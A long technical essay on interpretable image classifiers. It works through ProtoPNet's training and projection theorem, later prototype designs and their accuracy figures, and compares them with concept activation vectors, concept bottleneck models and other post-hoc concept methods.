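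Suppose latent patches are single numbers and a photograph has patches at 1, 4 and 9. Its own class has prototypes at 2 and 12, and another class has one at 7. The closest match within the class is between 1 and 2, which adds 1 to the sum in the cluster cost. The closest match with the other class is between 9 and 7, which adds −4 to the sum in the separation cost. The prototype at 12 affects neither cost for this photograph. If it is also not the closest match for any other photograph of its class, the cluster cost never draws it towards the data, but the separation cost can still push it and the patches of other classes apart.

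The cluster cost resembles $R_2$, which draws each example towards a prototype, but it draws one patch of the image instead of the whole image, and only towards a prototype of the correct class. This stage has no term like $R_1$, which draws each prototype towards an example; projection does this later.

During the first pass through this stage, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Chen and colleagues reason that the negative weights punish a photograph for resembling prototypes of the wrong class, which forces the encoder to keep the classes apart. The negative weights turn out to contribute less than this suggests. Write $S_k$ for the sum of the ten similarity scores of class $k$, and $T$ for the sum of all 2,000. The total for class $k$ is

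$$S_k - 0.5\,(T - S_k) = 1.5\,S_k - 0.5\,T.$$

The term $0.5\,T$ is the same for all classes, and adding the same amount to every total doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so weights of 1 and −0.5 give exactly the same probabilities as weights of 1.5 and 0. With only the two sparrow prototypes, for example, the totals are 3.23 and −0.53, and their difference of 3.76 is 1.5 times the difference between the raw scores. When a photograph resembles the prototypes of a wrong class, the correct class loses probability, but this would happen without negative weights too, because under softmax raising one class's total lowers the probabilities of the others.

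### Stage two: projection

The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its own class:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in Z_j} \lVert z - p_j\rVert,$$

where $Z_j$ contains all the latent patches of that class. With about 30 training photographs per species, each prototype has roughly 1,470 patches to choose from. The search takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass through the training set.

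The instructions for *ProtoPNet*, the code by Chen, Li and colleagues, specify two versions of the training photographs. The first stage uses copies altered by a program, a common way to enlarge a small dataset. Projection uses the originals, so the picture attached to a prototype comes from an unaltered photograph.

Projection removes the inaccuracy of a decoded picture, because the prototype and the patch are now the same list of numbers. The photograph that supplied the patch gets the maximum score, which is 9.21 with the value of $\varepsilon$ used above. If training adjusts the encoder again, the patch's numbers change while the prototype stays the same, so the network needs another projection.

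### Stage three: refitting the last layer

The third stage keeps the encoder and the prototypes fixed and adjusts only the weights of the last layer. It minimises

$$\text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{k}\ \sum_{j \notin P_k} |w_{kj}|,$$

where $w_{kj}$ is the weight of prototype $j$ for class $k$. The penalty applies only to weights between a prototype and a class it does not belong to, and it pushes most of them towards zero. With everything else fixed, the problem is convex, which means that any solution the search settles on is as good as any other.

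Chen and colleagues want these weights near zero because a negative weight amounts to reasoning by elimination, such as "this is a clay-coloured sparrow because it doesn't have the head of a Brewer's sparrow". People find it easier to check one resemblance than a long list of absent ones. The refitting also improves accuracy.

Getting rid of negative weights is harder in practice. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) could not make the last layer sparse when the weights between classes started at −0.5, so they started them at 0. After refitting on the bird photographs, 99.3 per cent of the 400,000 weights were close to zero, leaving about 2,800. But refitting also made some weights negative, so the network still classified partly by elimination. There was about one negative weight for every four positive ones, though the ratio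 varied widely between runs. On animal pictures with many labels each, negative weights were nearly as common as positive ones.

An optional last step, pruning, removes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several different classes, because such prototypes usually show background. In the bird experiment of Schlinge and colleagues, pruning removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, and average accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent. They take this as a sign that background prototypes contribute to the classification, but the drop is smaller than the variation between runs.

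### How much protection the projection theorem gives

Moving 2,000 prototypes at once could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem about when it does not. It concerns a photograph that the network classifies correctly before projection, and it assumes the following:

- For every prototype, the photograph's nearest latent patch is the same before and after projection.
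- Each prototype moves by only a limited fraction of its distance to that patch, and all prototypes of the correct class have a patch fairly close by.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, $m'$, with a weight of 1 for their own class and 0 for the others.

A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the limits in the second assumption. Whatever its value, a prototype of a wrong class may move by at most about a fifth of its distance to the patch. Under these assumptions, projection can lower the total for the correct class, or raise the total for any other class, by at most

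$$\Delta = m' \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big).$$

If the two highest totals are at least $2\Delta$ apart, the prediction stays the same.

The product $(1+\delta)(2-\delta)$ lies between 2 and 2.25. With ten prototypes per class, $\Delta$ is therefore between 6.9 and 8.1, and the two highest totals must differ by about 14 to 16. Softmax turns a difference of 13.9 into a probability ratio of about a million, so the theorem covers a photograph only if the network gives the right species at least a million times the probability of the runner-up. Chen and colleagues describe such predictions as made "with some confidence", which understates the requirement. The ratio is this large because the bound adds up the worst case for each prototype. With one prototype per class, a ratio of four or five would be enough.

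The bound is also loose when prototypes hardly move. As $\delta$ approaches 0, the permitted movement and the actual change in the totals both shrink to 0, but $\Delta$ approaches $10 \log 2$, or about 6.9. The theorem therefore allows for a change of about 6.9 points even when prototypes already coincide with training patches.

The excess comes from the way the bound treats the formula, and the same assumptions support a better one. Let $u$ be the squared distance from a correct-class prototype to the patch before projection, and $u'$ the squared distance afterwards. The limit on movement gives $u' \le (1+\delta)\,u$. The fall in the similarity score is

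$$\log\frac{u+1}{u'+1} + \log\frac{u'+\varepsilon}{u+\varepsilon}.$$

If $u'$ is larger than $u$, the first term is negative and the second is at most $\log(1+\delta)$. If $u'$ is smaller, the score rises. Ten prototypes can therefore lower the correct total by at most $10\log(1+\delta)$, which does go to zero with $\delta$. By a similar argument, a wrong class's total can rise by at most $-20\log(2-\sqrt{1+\delta})$, provided $\delta$ is below about 0.44. For $\delta = 0.1$, where prototypes move by less than 5 per cent of their distance to the patch, the required difference drops from 14.7 to about 2. The right species then needs to be only about seven times as probable as the runner-up.

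The theorem assumes that the weights between classes are 0, but its conclusion also holds at the first projection, when those weights are −0.5. As shown above, these weights rank the classes exactly as weights of 0 would, although the required gap between the network's own totals is then one and a half times as large. In later cycles the refitted weights differ from prototype to prototype, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also covers only predictions. A prototype can move to a patch that shows something else, such as a branch behind the bird, without changing the predicted species.

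### The original accuracy figures

Chen and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on bird photographs cropped to the bird, using the boxes supplied with the dataset. They compared it with plain networks trained on the same pictures. The figures are averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Encoder | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
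| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

The prototype networks all have accuracies between 76.1 and 80.2 per cent, a narrower range than that of the plain networks. Prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest encoders and lowered it by up to 3.5 points for the stronger ones. With ResNet-152, errors rose from 18.5 to 22.0 per hundred photographs, an increase of almost a fifth.

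On cropped photographs, adding the class totals of three ProtoPNets with different encoders raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent, close to that of the best specialised networks of the time. The combined network's answer can still be explained as a sum of similarities, but to 30 prototypes per class. The comparison favours ProtoPNet because the other networks in the table were not combined with copies built on other encoders. On uncropped photographs, single ProtoPNets scored 72.7 to 75.7 per cent, between 4 and 6 points less than with cropping, and three combined scored 80.8 per cent.

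Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stanford Cars, a collection of photographs of 196 car models. ProtoPNet's accuracy came within 3 percentage points of the plain networks' accuracy, and three networks combined reached 91.4 per cent.

Later researchers got quite different figures for the same design. Schlinge and colleagues reached only 70.2 per cent on cropped birds with a ResNet-50 encoder. They expected a loss because their training procedure differed from the original. They trained no plain network for comparison. In the same set-up, ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, scored 67.3, and PIP-Net, which has no separate prototype vectors, scored 74.0. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, report that networks of this kind are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. They found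 ProtoPNet much less sensitive when it compared two lists of numbers by direction instead of distance.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs often match or beat a plain network with the same encoder. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) present AMP, which keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles so that they don't duplicate each other. They also retrained ProtoPNet and several later designs, including ProtoArgNet from 2025. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training and lets only the encoder adapt. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves a trained encoder unchanged and fits prototypes to its output.

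| Source | Design | Encoder | Birds, plain | Birds, prototypes | Cars, plain | Cars, prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| | ProtoArgNet | VGG-16 | 76.5 | 82.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 90.3 |
| | AMP | VGG-16 | 76.5 | 84.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | | ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 88.4 | 88.0 | 92.0 |
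| Carretero and colleagues | OPAL | ResNet-50 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 84.3 |
| | | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.2 | 85.6 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| | | EfficientNet-V2 L | 84.1 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 89.4 |
| Janusz and colleagues | ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| | | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 | 87.6 | 92.4 | 92.6 |
| | | DeiT-Small | 86.9 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 91.0 |

Accuracies from different papers are hard to compare. The plain ResNet-50 scores 72.6 per cent on birds in one paper, 84.5 in another and 85.1 in a third, where it was first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. OPAL gains 8.2 points with this encoder but still scores below the plain network in the other two papers. LucidPPN, an older design from 2025 that separates colour from shape and texture, scores 81.5 per cent with ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is 2.7 points below the plain network of Carretero and colleagues and 6.9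 below that of Janusz and colleagues.

Some published tables also compare models that use different encoders. Carretero and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 79.2 per cent, 5 points below a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny, but Chen and colleagues reported that figure in 2019 for ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, an older and weaker encoder.

Across five datasets and nine encoders, OPAL matched or exceeded the plain network in 39 of 45 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.94 points over all 45. Little of this gain seems to come from comparing parts. In one test, Carretero and colleagues kept the fixed prototypes but averaged each prototype's activation over the whole grid instead of taking the highest value, and removed the competition between prototypes for each position. This version reached 85.0 per cent accuracy on birds and 90.6 on cars. The full design reached 85.6 and 90.3, and the plain ConvNeXt-Tiny reached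 84.2 and 87.8. The fixed arrangement of the classes accounts for most of the improvement, and a network without part-based explanations could use it too.

AMP depends more on its right-angle constraint. Without it, accuracy on birds with ResNet-50 fell from 88.4 to 85.2 per cent, level with the plain network. PMG, a specialised bird classifier without prototypes, was 0.3 to 0.8 points more accurate than AMP with each of the four encoders that Jia and colleagues tried.

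The bird and car datasets are small by current standards. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, ProtoQuant with ResNet-50 reached 77.9 per cent accuracy, against 80.9 per cent for the plain network. With two larger encoders, the gap was 1.3 and 0.6 points. Prototypes no longer reduce accuracy as much as they once did, at least in designs that relax the original rules about what a prototype is.

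### What designs without projection give up

AMP, OPAL, ProtoQuant and PIP-Net do not use projection. PIP-Net has no vectors to project because it treats each number in the encoder's output as a similarity score. Omitting projection simplifies training. OPAL trains in a single stage without a cluster or separation loss, and ProtoQuant takes about half as long per pass through the data as training the whole network. None of the published comparisons shows how much projection itself lowers accuracy, because each design also changes the similarity formula or the training of the encoder.

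OPAL loses the direct link between a prototype and a picture. Each prototype is a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, fixed before the network processes any photograph, so what it responds to depends entirely on the encoder. Carretero and colleagues illustrate a prototype with the patches that activate it most in several photographs of the predicted class. In their examples, one prototype responds to the ears of Abyssinian cats, although its numbers were not copied from a patch of an ear.

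AMP also finds a training patch for each prototype after training. The patch is the one with the highest score, and in AMP this need not be the most similar one. The score is proportional to the squared inner product

$$(u \cdot f)^2,$$

where $u$ is the prototype and $f$ the latent patch. Take a prototype at (1, 0). A patch at (1, 0), identical to it, scores 1. A patch at (3, 4) points in a quite different direction and scores 9, because it is longer. A patch at (−3, 4) scores 9 as well. In ProtoPNet, by contrast, no patch can outscore one that coincides with the prototype.

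ProtoQuant keeps its prototypes closer to the training data. Each latent patch pulls the most similar prototype towards itself, so a prototype settles near the average of the patches assigned to it. Janusz and colleagues consider ProtoQuant and ProtoPNet grounded in the training data, but not PIP-Net. However, an average generally doesn't equal any of the patches it came from, so a person sees patches near the prototype rather than the prototype itself.

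ProtoQuant's accuracy also depends on using many prototypes. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, it classified 87.8 per cent of the bird photographs correctly when every prototype could count towards every species. When Janusz and colleagues limited each species to its ten strongest prototypes, as in ProtoPNet, accuracy fell to 67.2 per cent. Further training after imposing this limit raised it to 86.1 per cent.

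## The argument that the network explains itself, and the rival of concepts found after training

Newer designs classify well without projection, so accuracy doesn't depend on an exact match between a prototype and a training patch. The match is there to help explain the classification. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with methods that interpret a network after training, and write that its explanations "are actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". How far this claim holds depends on several assumptions that they do not list separately.

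### Five premises

Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Spelled out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The prediction depends only on the similarity scores between the photograph and the prototypes, which the last layer combines in a sum that a person can read.
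2. Each prototype is the encoding of a known patch of a training photograph.
3. A high similarity score means a likeness that a person can see.
4. The region highlighted in the photograph is the region that the network compared with the prototype.
5. The prototypes are few enough, and different enough from one another, for a person to follow the decision.

If all five premises are true, someone who looks at the pictures and the scores knows why the network chose a species. ProtoPNet's design guarantees premises 1 and 2, because the last layer receives only the 2,000 scores and projection copies every prototype from a patch. Premises 3 to 5 are claims about trained networks that only experiments can settle.

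Both guarantees can hold even when the explanation is worthless. An encoder could recognise the species by some method nobody understands and then write the answer into all 49 latent patches, as 0.1 for a clay-coloured sparrow and 0.9 for a Brewer's sparrow. After projection, every prototype of the first species is 0.1 and every prototype of the second is 0.9. A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 9.21 against each prototype of its own species and 0.94 against each of the other's, so summing the scores gives the right answer. Premises 1 and 2 hold exactly, but a picture of a wing next to the score of 9.21 explains nothing, because a patch of sky would have scored the same.

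Training does not discourage such an encoder, because its cluster cost is zero, the lowest possible value, and its separation cost is also low. Real encoders are presumably less extreme, but we can't tell from the design alone how much less.

### Rudin's case for built-in explanations

The best-known defence of built-in explanations comes from Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop the Bayesian Case Model, Li and colleagues' network and ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin opposes the common practice of training a model that nobody can follow and then fitting a second model to explain it. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computes. A completely faithful second model would be the same as the first and make the original unnecessary, so any separate explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is right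 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell.

Even an explanation model that matches every prediction of the original model can misdescribe how the original computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the predictions of one that does not.

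Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. A list of three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suspects such cases are common, because limited data usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large set probably includes a model that people can understand.

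The argument is most convincing for tables of meaningful features, such as age and number of offences. For pictures, Rudin concedes that there is no clear definition of interpretability, and offers ProtoPNet as an example of what it could mean. The accuracy figures for recent prototype networks support her view that the loss of accuracy can be small, but they can't establish that the accurate networks are also understandable, which depends on premises 3 to 5. *No silver bullet* objects more generally that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model. For language models, the trade-off is also still in dispute. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) supports Rudin's aim, but estimates that models with understandable computations would have to be much larger than ordinary ones to match their abilities, which it considers impractical at present.

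Rudin's claim that separate explanations must be wrong goes too far, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The statement "With two fewer earlier offences, this person would have been rated low-risk" can be exactly true of a program while describing only a small part of how the program works. Built-in explanations are also incomplete. A sheet of prototype pictures with their scores omits the encoder, which performs nearly all of ProtoPNet's computation.

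The COMPAS example is harder to answer, and it applies to prototypes too. A person sees a patch with a wing and concludes that the network compares wings, but the distance may depend on something that usually accompanies wings. The person would then be wrong about what the network compares, even though the arithmetic on the sheet is correct.

### The encoder stays opaque

*(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) applies this argument to neural networks in general. It argues that a transparent model is not necessarily comprehensible, and that turning understandable inputs into complex internal representations makes a model harder to comprehend. ProtoPNet transforms its inputs in this way before comparing them with prototypes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which pass through more than a hundred layers in the deepest encoders.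 A person can follow only the comparison and the sum at the end. *Birds look like cars* (2025) concludes that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable".

One reasonable reply is that radiologists can't describe how their visual system recognises a tumour either, yet people still accept their explanations when they compare a suspected tumour with typical ones. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet to resemble this way of justifying a judgement. But a colleague looking at the same two scans can judge the resemblance independently, because people see in much the same way. Premise 3 is the claim that a network's measure of similarity also matches people's. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points out that this does not follow from the design, since two inputs can be close in latent space without sharing any feature that a person would recognise.

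*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) helpfully recommends treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input. A prototype explanation is exact from the similarity scores onwards, but it does not describe how the network computed them.

### Testing a network for stripes

Many people already have an accurate network and don't want to train another. Been Kim, the first author of the Bayesian Case Model, developed a method for them a few years later. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call it testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, it takes these steps:

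1. A person collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In some tests, 30 pictures of the concept were enough.
2. The network processes both sets, and a program records the activations, the numbers that the network computes at one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns a boundary between the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ has length 1, stands at right angles to this boundary and points to the striped side.
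4. For each zebra photograph $x$ with activations $z$, the program computes the sensitivity

$$S(x) = \nabla h(z)\cdot v,$$

where $h(z)$ is the network's score for "zebra". The sensitivity is the rate at which this score rises as the activations move in the direction $v$.

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity.

Any two sets of pictures produce some vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and accept a concept only if the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

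Suppose the layer has only two activations. To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces the classifier with a simpler method that *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes, taking the difference between the averages of the two groups. If the striped pictures average (4, 6) and the random ones (1, 2), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives $v$ = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows the sensitivities of four zebra photographs for this direction and for a slightly different one.

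| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity, $v$ = (0.6, 0.8) | Sensitivity, $v$ = (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.2 |

With the first direction, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The gradients differ between photographs because the layers after the chosen one are not linear. If the chosen layer feeds straight into an ordinary last layer, every photograph has the same gradient, and the score can only be 0 or 1.

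Averages are also much quicker to compute than classifiers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the vector from the average of all the pictures to the average of the striped ones. This vector has the same direction as the difference above when the two groups are equally large. The method was on average 46.4 times as fast as the usual classifier and led to similar conclusions.

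Kim and colleagues tested the method in a case where they could check its answers independently. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word matched the picture. A network that relied on the words would fail when they were removed. By this test, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while some relied on the word for cucumbers. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern, whereas people who judged from heat maps did little better than guessing. The test is persuasive but small, with results for two classes and a choice between only two concepts.

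The method's main advantage over prototypes is that a person can ask about a concept that wasn't used in training. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network's score for grade 1 was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to give this sign less weight. A person using ProtoPNet can't ask about a concept of their choice, because they can only inspect the prototypes that training produced.

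Rudin's argument about imitation doesn't quite fit TCAV, which differentiates the original network instead of fitting a second one to its predictions. But the derivative only describes the effect of very small changes. If a photograph already contains so many stripes that more would not raise the zebra score, the sensitivity is zero, even though the network would fail without them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also lists, as a condition of faithfulness, that the network has trained on the altered states used to define the explanation. TCAV does not meet this condition, because nobody trains an image classifier on activations shifted towards "striped".

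### A yes-or-no vote near zero

A different sample of random pictures can easily change the vector's direction. In the table, turning it by 16 degrees changes photograph C's value from 0.2 to −0.2, which lowers the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.5.

More examples do not always solve this. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, explain that the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, but the score need not settle down with it. If a concept has no influence on a class, its estimated sensitivity lands above or below zero by chance, however small the error becomes. They replace the yes-or-no vote with

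$$\Phi(\alpha\, S(x)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it rises. With $\alpha$ = 1, the average vote in the example is 0.61 for the first direction and 0.63 for the second.

The usual remedy is to divide the examples into several groups, compute a vector from each and average the scores. Each vector is then noisier because it is computed from fewer examples. Under a simplified statistical model, Schnoor and colleagues prove that a single vector with a smooth vote can match the mean of this average with no more variance. Separately, the score for a single concept also varies from layer to layer. *GCAV* (2025) measures this variation and proposes a way of combining the layers to reduce it.

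### Accurate classifiers of the wrong thing

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept in its predictions. The accuracy of the linear classifier is supposed to measure the first, and the sensitivities the second. Both measures depend on the vector representing the concept it is named after.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this for 148 concepts, such as horse and building, in a standard image network. They trained a horse classifier in the usual way, on 50 pictures with horses and 50 without. Next they collected 50 pictures that it wrongly labelled as containing horses, and trained a second classifier to tell these from other pictures without horses, so none of its training pictures contained a horse. Across all 148 concepts, classifiers of this second kind still detected the real concept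 with 74 per cent accuracy on average, compared with 81 per cent for the normal ones and 50 per cent for guessing.

The two kinds of vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. For "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, the similarity was only 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary concept classifiers rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

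The experiment shows that high accuracy does not prove that a vector represents its concept. The experiment is less reliable as a measure of how much the ordinary vectors depend on context. The first classifier selected the training pictures for the second, so the two vectors would be somewhat alike whatever they represent. Some wrongly accepted pictures may also share real features of the concept. For example, a classifier trained on donkeys would recognise many horses because the two animals look similar.

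Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, partly avoid the question of names by showing patches, as the end of this section describes. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses language models to provide a cleaner test for methods that do attach a name. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let $N$ be the same for the food. One classifier scores reviews by $T$, another by $T + 0.5N$. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the others. Both classifiers separate the two groups perfectly, but the second one's score also depends on the opinion of the food.

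Klein trained many linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, using reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90 per cent of the time. Klein then compared the classifiers that were statistically as accurate as the best one. For Qwen2.5-7B, reversing only the opinion of the food shifted their service scores by 54 to 83 per cent of the average gap between good and bad service. In classifiers that distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, changing the person's gender shifted the score by 9 to 42 per cent of the corresponding gap.

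The training examples caused most of this shift. When the opinions of food and service agreed only half the time, the best classifiers for the same model shifted by 2 to 28 per cent. Klein also found a partial remedy for correlated data, though it requires someone to suspect the influence of food first. The remedy is to remove the direction associated with food and choose the classifier that does best on reviews with opposite opinions of food and service. This cut the shift from 69 to 34 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy.

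Klein measured what the scores respond to in a text, but did not test how the language model uses that information. Still, if a TCAV vector labelled "service" contains some of the direction for food, a network whose output depends only on food will have a positive sensitivity to "service". The COMPAS explanation had the same problem, though it relied on an imitation of the model rather than a derivative.

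### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

Instead of asking about a particular concept, some methods search a trained network for directions and leave a person to name them afterwards.

ACE, short for Automatic Concept-based Explanations, dates from 2019 and builds on concept activation vectors. It cuts pictures of a class into segments of several sizes, which might show a striped flank or a piece of grass. It groups segments with similar activations and computes a TCAV score for each group. A person looks at the segments in each group and decides what they have in common.

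CRAFT, or Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, uses cropped pieces of pictures. It arranges their activations in a table $A$, with one row for each crop, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to it:

$$A \approx UW.$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If one direction seems to mix several things, the program can repeat the search in an earlier layer. It estimates a concept's importance by varying the amounts in $U$ and recording how the class score changes.

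A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Its training lowers

$$\lVert z - Dh\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i,$$

where $z$ holds the activations, $h$ the non-negative amounts of the features, and each column of $D$ the direction of one feature. Directions normally have length 1. Suppose $z$ is (3, 3) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The first two rebuild $z$ with amounts of 3 and 3, which add up to 6. The diagonal does it alone with an amount of about 4.24, so the penalty favours the diagonal.

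The list of features is usually longer than the list of activations because of a hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues explain that a space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles.

| | Part prototypes with projection | Concept activation vectors | ACE, CRAFT, sparse autoencoders |
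|---|---|---|---|
| Who names the concept | The viewer, from a training patch | The person who chooses the examples | A person or a language model, from typical examples |
| Does the prediction use it? | Yes, by design | Sensitivities test this | A separate test has to establish it |
| Must the network be retrained? | Yes | No | No, though an autoencoder needs its own training |
| How it can mislead | The score may depend on something other than what the viewer notices | The vector may follow something correlated with the concept | One direction may mix several concepts, or several may share one |

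Whether people name a concept before or after finding it affects how carefully they check it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues observe that researchers often scrutinise directions found by unsupervised search, because they have to work out what these mean, but rarely question a vector they trained to represent "horse". A prototype also has no name at first, but a patch that clearly shows a beak suggests one so strongly that the viewer may not consider another.

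### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model bases its prediction on concepts named in advance. The encoder estimates concepts that are labeled in the training data, and the last layer receives only these estimates. For birds, the concepts could come from the 312 attributes that workers recorded for the standard photographs. The explanation for a species is then a sum over entries such as "striped wing" and "yellow belly", which readers can understand without a picture.

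*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which a model can be opaque. A model is semantically opaque to someone if its decisions rest on features that mean nothing to that person, and causally opaque if the person can't understand how it reaches its decisions. The paper's example is a network that decides whether a coloured digit is odd or even from two concepts that mean something to a reader, number and colour. If most of the even digits in training happened to be red, the last layer might give weight to colour. The reader could see that weight and object that colour has no bearing on whether a digit is even.

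*Birds look like cars* favors such models over prototype networks, partly because they have no projection step for an attacker to exploit. But they have the same opaque encoder, and their concept values can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose "striped wing" has a value of 0.91 for one sparrow and 0.99 for another. A reader takes both as a yes, but the last layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this leakage. The explanation must therefore replace premise 3 with the assumption that each value depends only on the concept it is named after. Labels let researchers measure the values' accuracy, but Klein's experiment shows that accurate values can still respond to something other than the named concept.

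Bottleneck models therefore fall outside a simple division between built-in explanations with unnamed prototypes and post-hoc explanations with named concepts, because their explanations are built in and use concepts that are named from the start. They require labelling and extra training. Schnoor and colleagues mention a later version that adds the bottleneck to a finished network without retraining it.

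### Prototypes from a frozen classifier

Prototypes can also come from a classifier that is already trained and frozen. Carretero and colleagues describe two such methods. One splits the classifier's last layer into part prototypes, using the same kind of factorisation as CRAFT. The other, EPIC, passes the final activations through a learned invertible transformation. Neither method changes the classifier's predictions.

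Chen and colleagues reject prototypes found after training because they "do not participate in the actual model computation". This objection is less clear for a reversible transformation. For example, a class score might be the sum of two activations, $z_1 + z_2$, with values 3 and 1. If we define $a = z_1 + z_2$ and $b = z_1 - z_2$, their values are 4 and 2, and the score is $1\cdot a + 0\cdot b$. The pair $(a, b)$ contains the same information as $(z_1, z_2)$, but one feature now contributes all 4 points, where before two features contributed 3 points and 1 point. Both sums are exactly right for every input, although the network never computed $a$ or $b$ as separate quantities.

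Exact agreement with the prediction is therefore not enough to determine which features to show a person. Infinitely many such pairs exist, so a method has to choose one for another reason, such as its features producing more coherent sets of pictures. ProtoPNet avoids the choice by computing one particular set of scores. Its explanation is therefore a record of intermediate steps, but those steps aren't necessarily easier to understand than an equivalent set. Carretero and colleagues see a different drawback in frozen classifiers, where prototypes can be no better than the features the network has already learned.

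Vasilakakis and Iakovidis freeze only the encoder and build a new classifier from prototypes. They divide each picture of the inside of the digestive tract into 196 patches, encode the patches with a network trained without labels, and group the encodings of normal and abnormal patches into clusters whose centres serve as prototypes. The program labels each patch by its similarity to the prototypes and classifies the picture by a vote of the patch labels. A separate set of if-then rules expresses the result in words such as "low" and "high" similarity.

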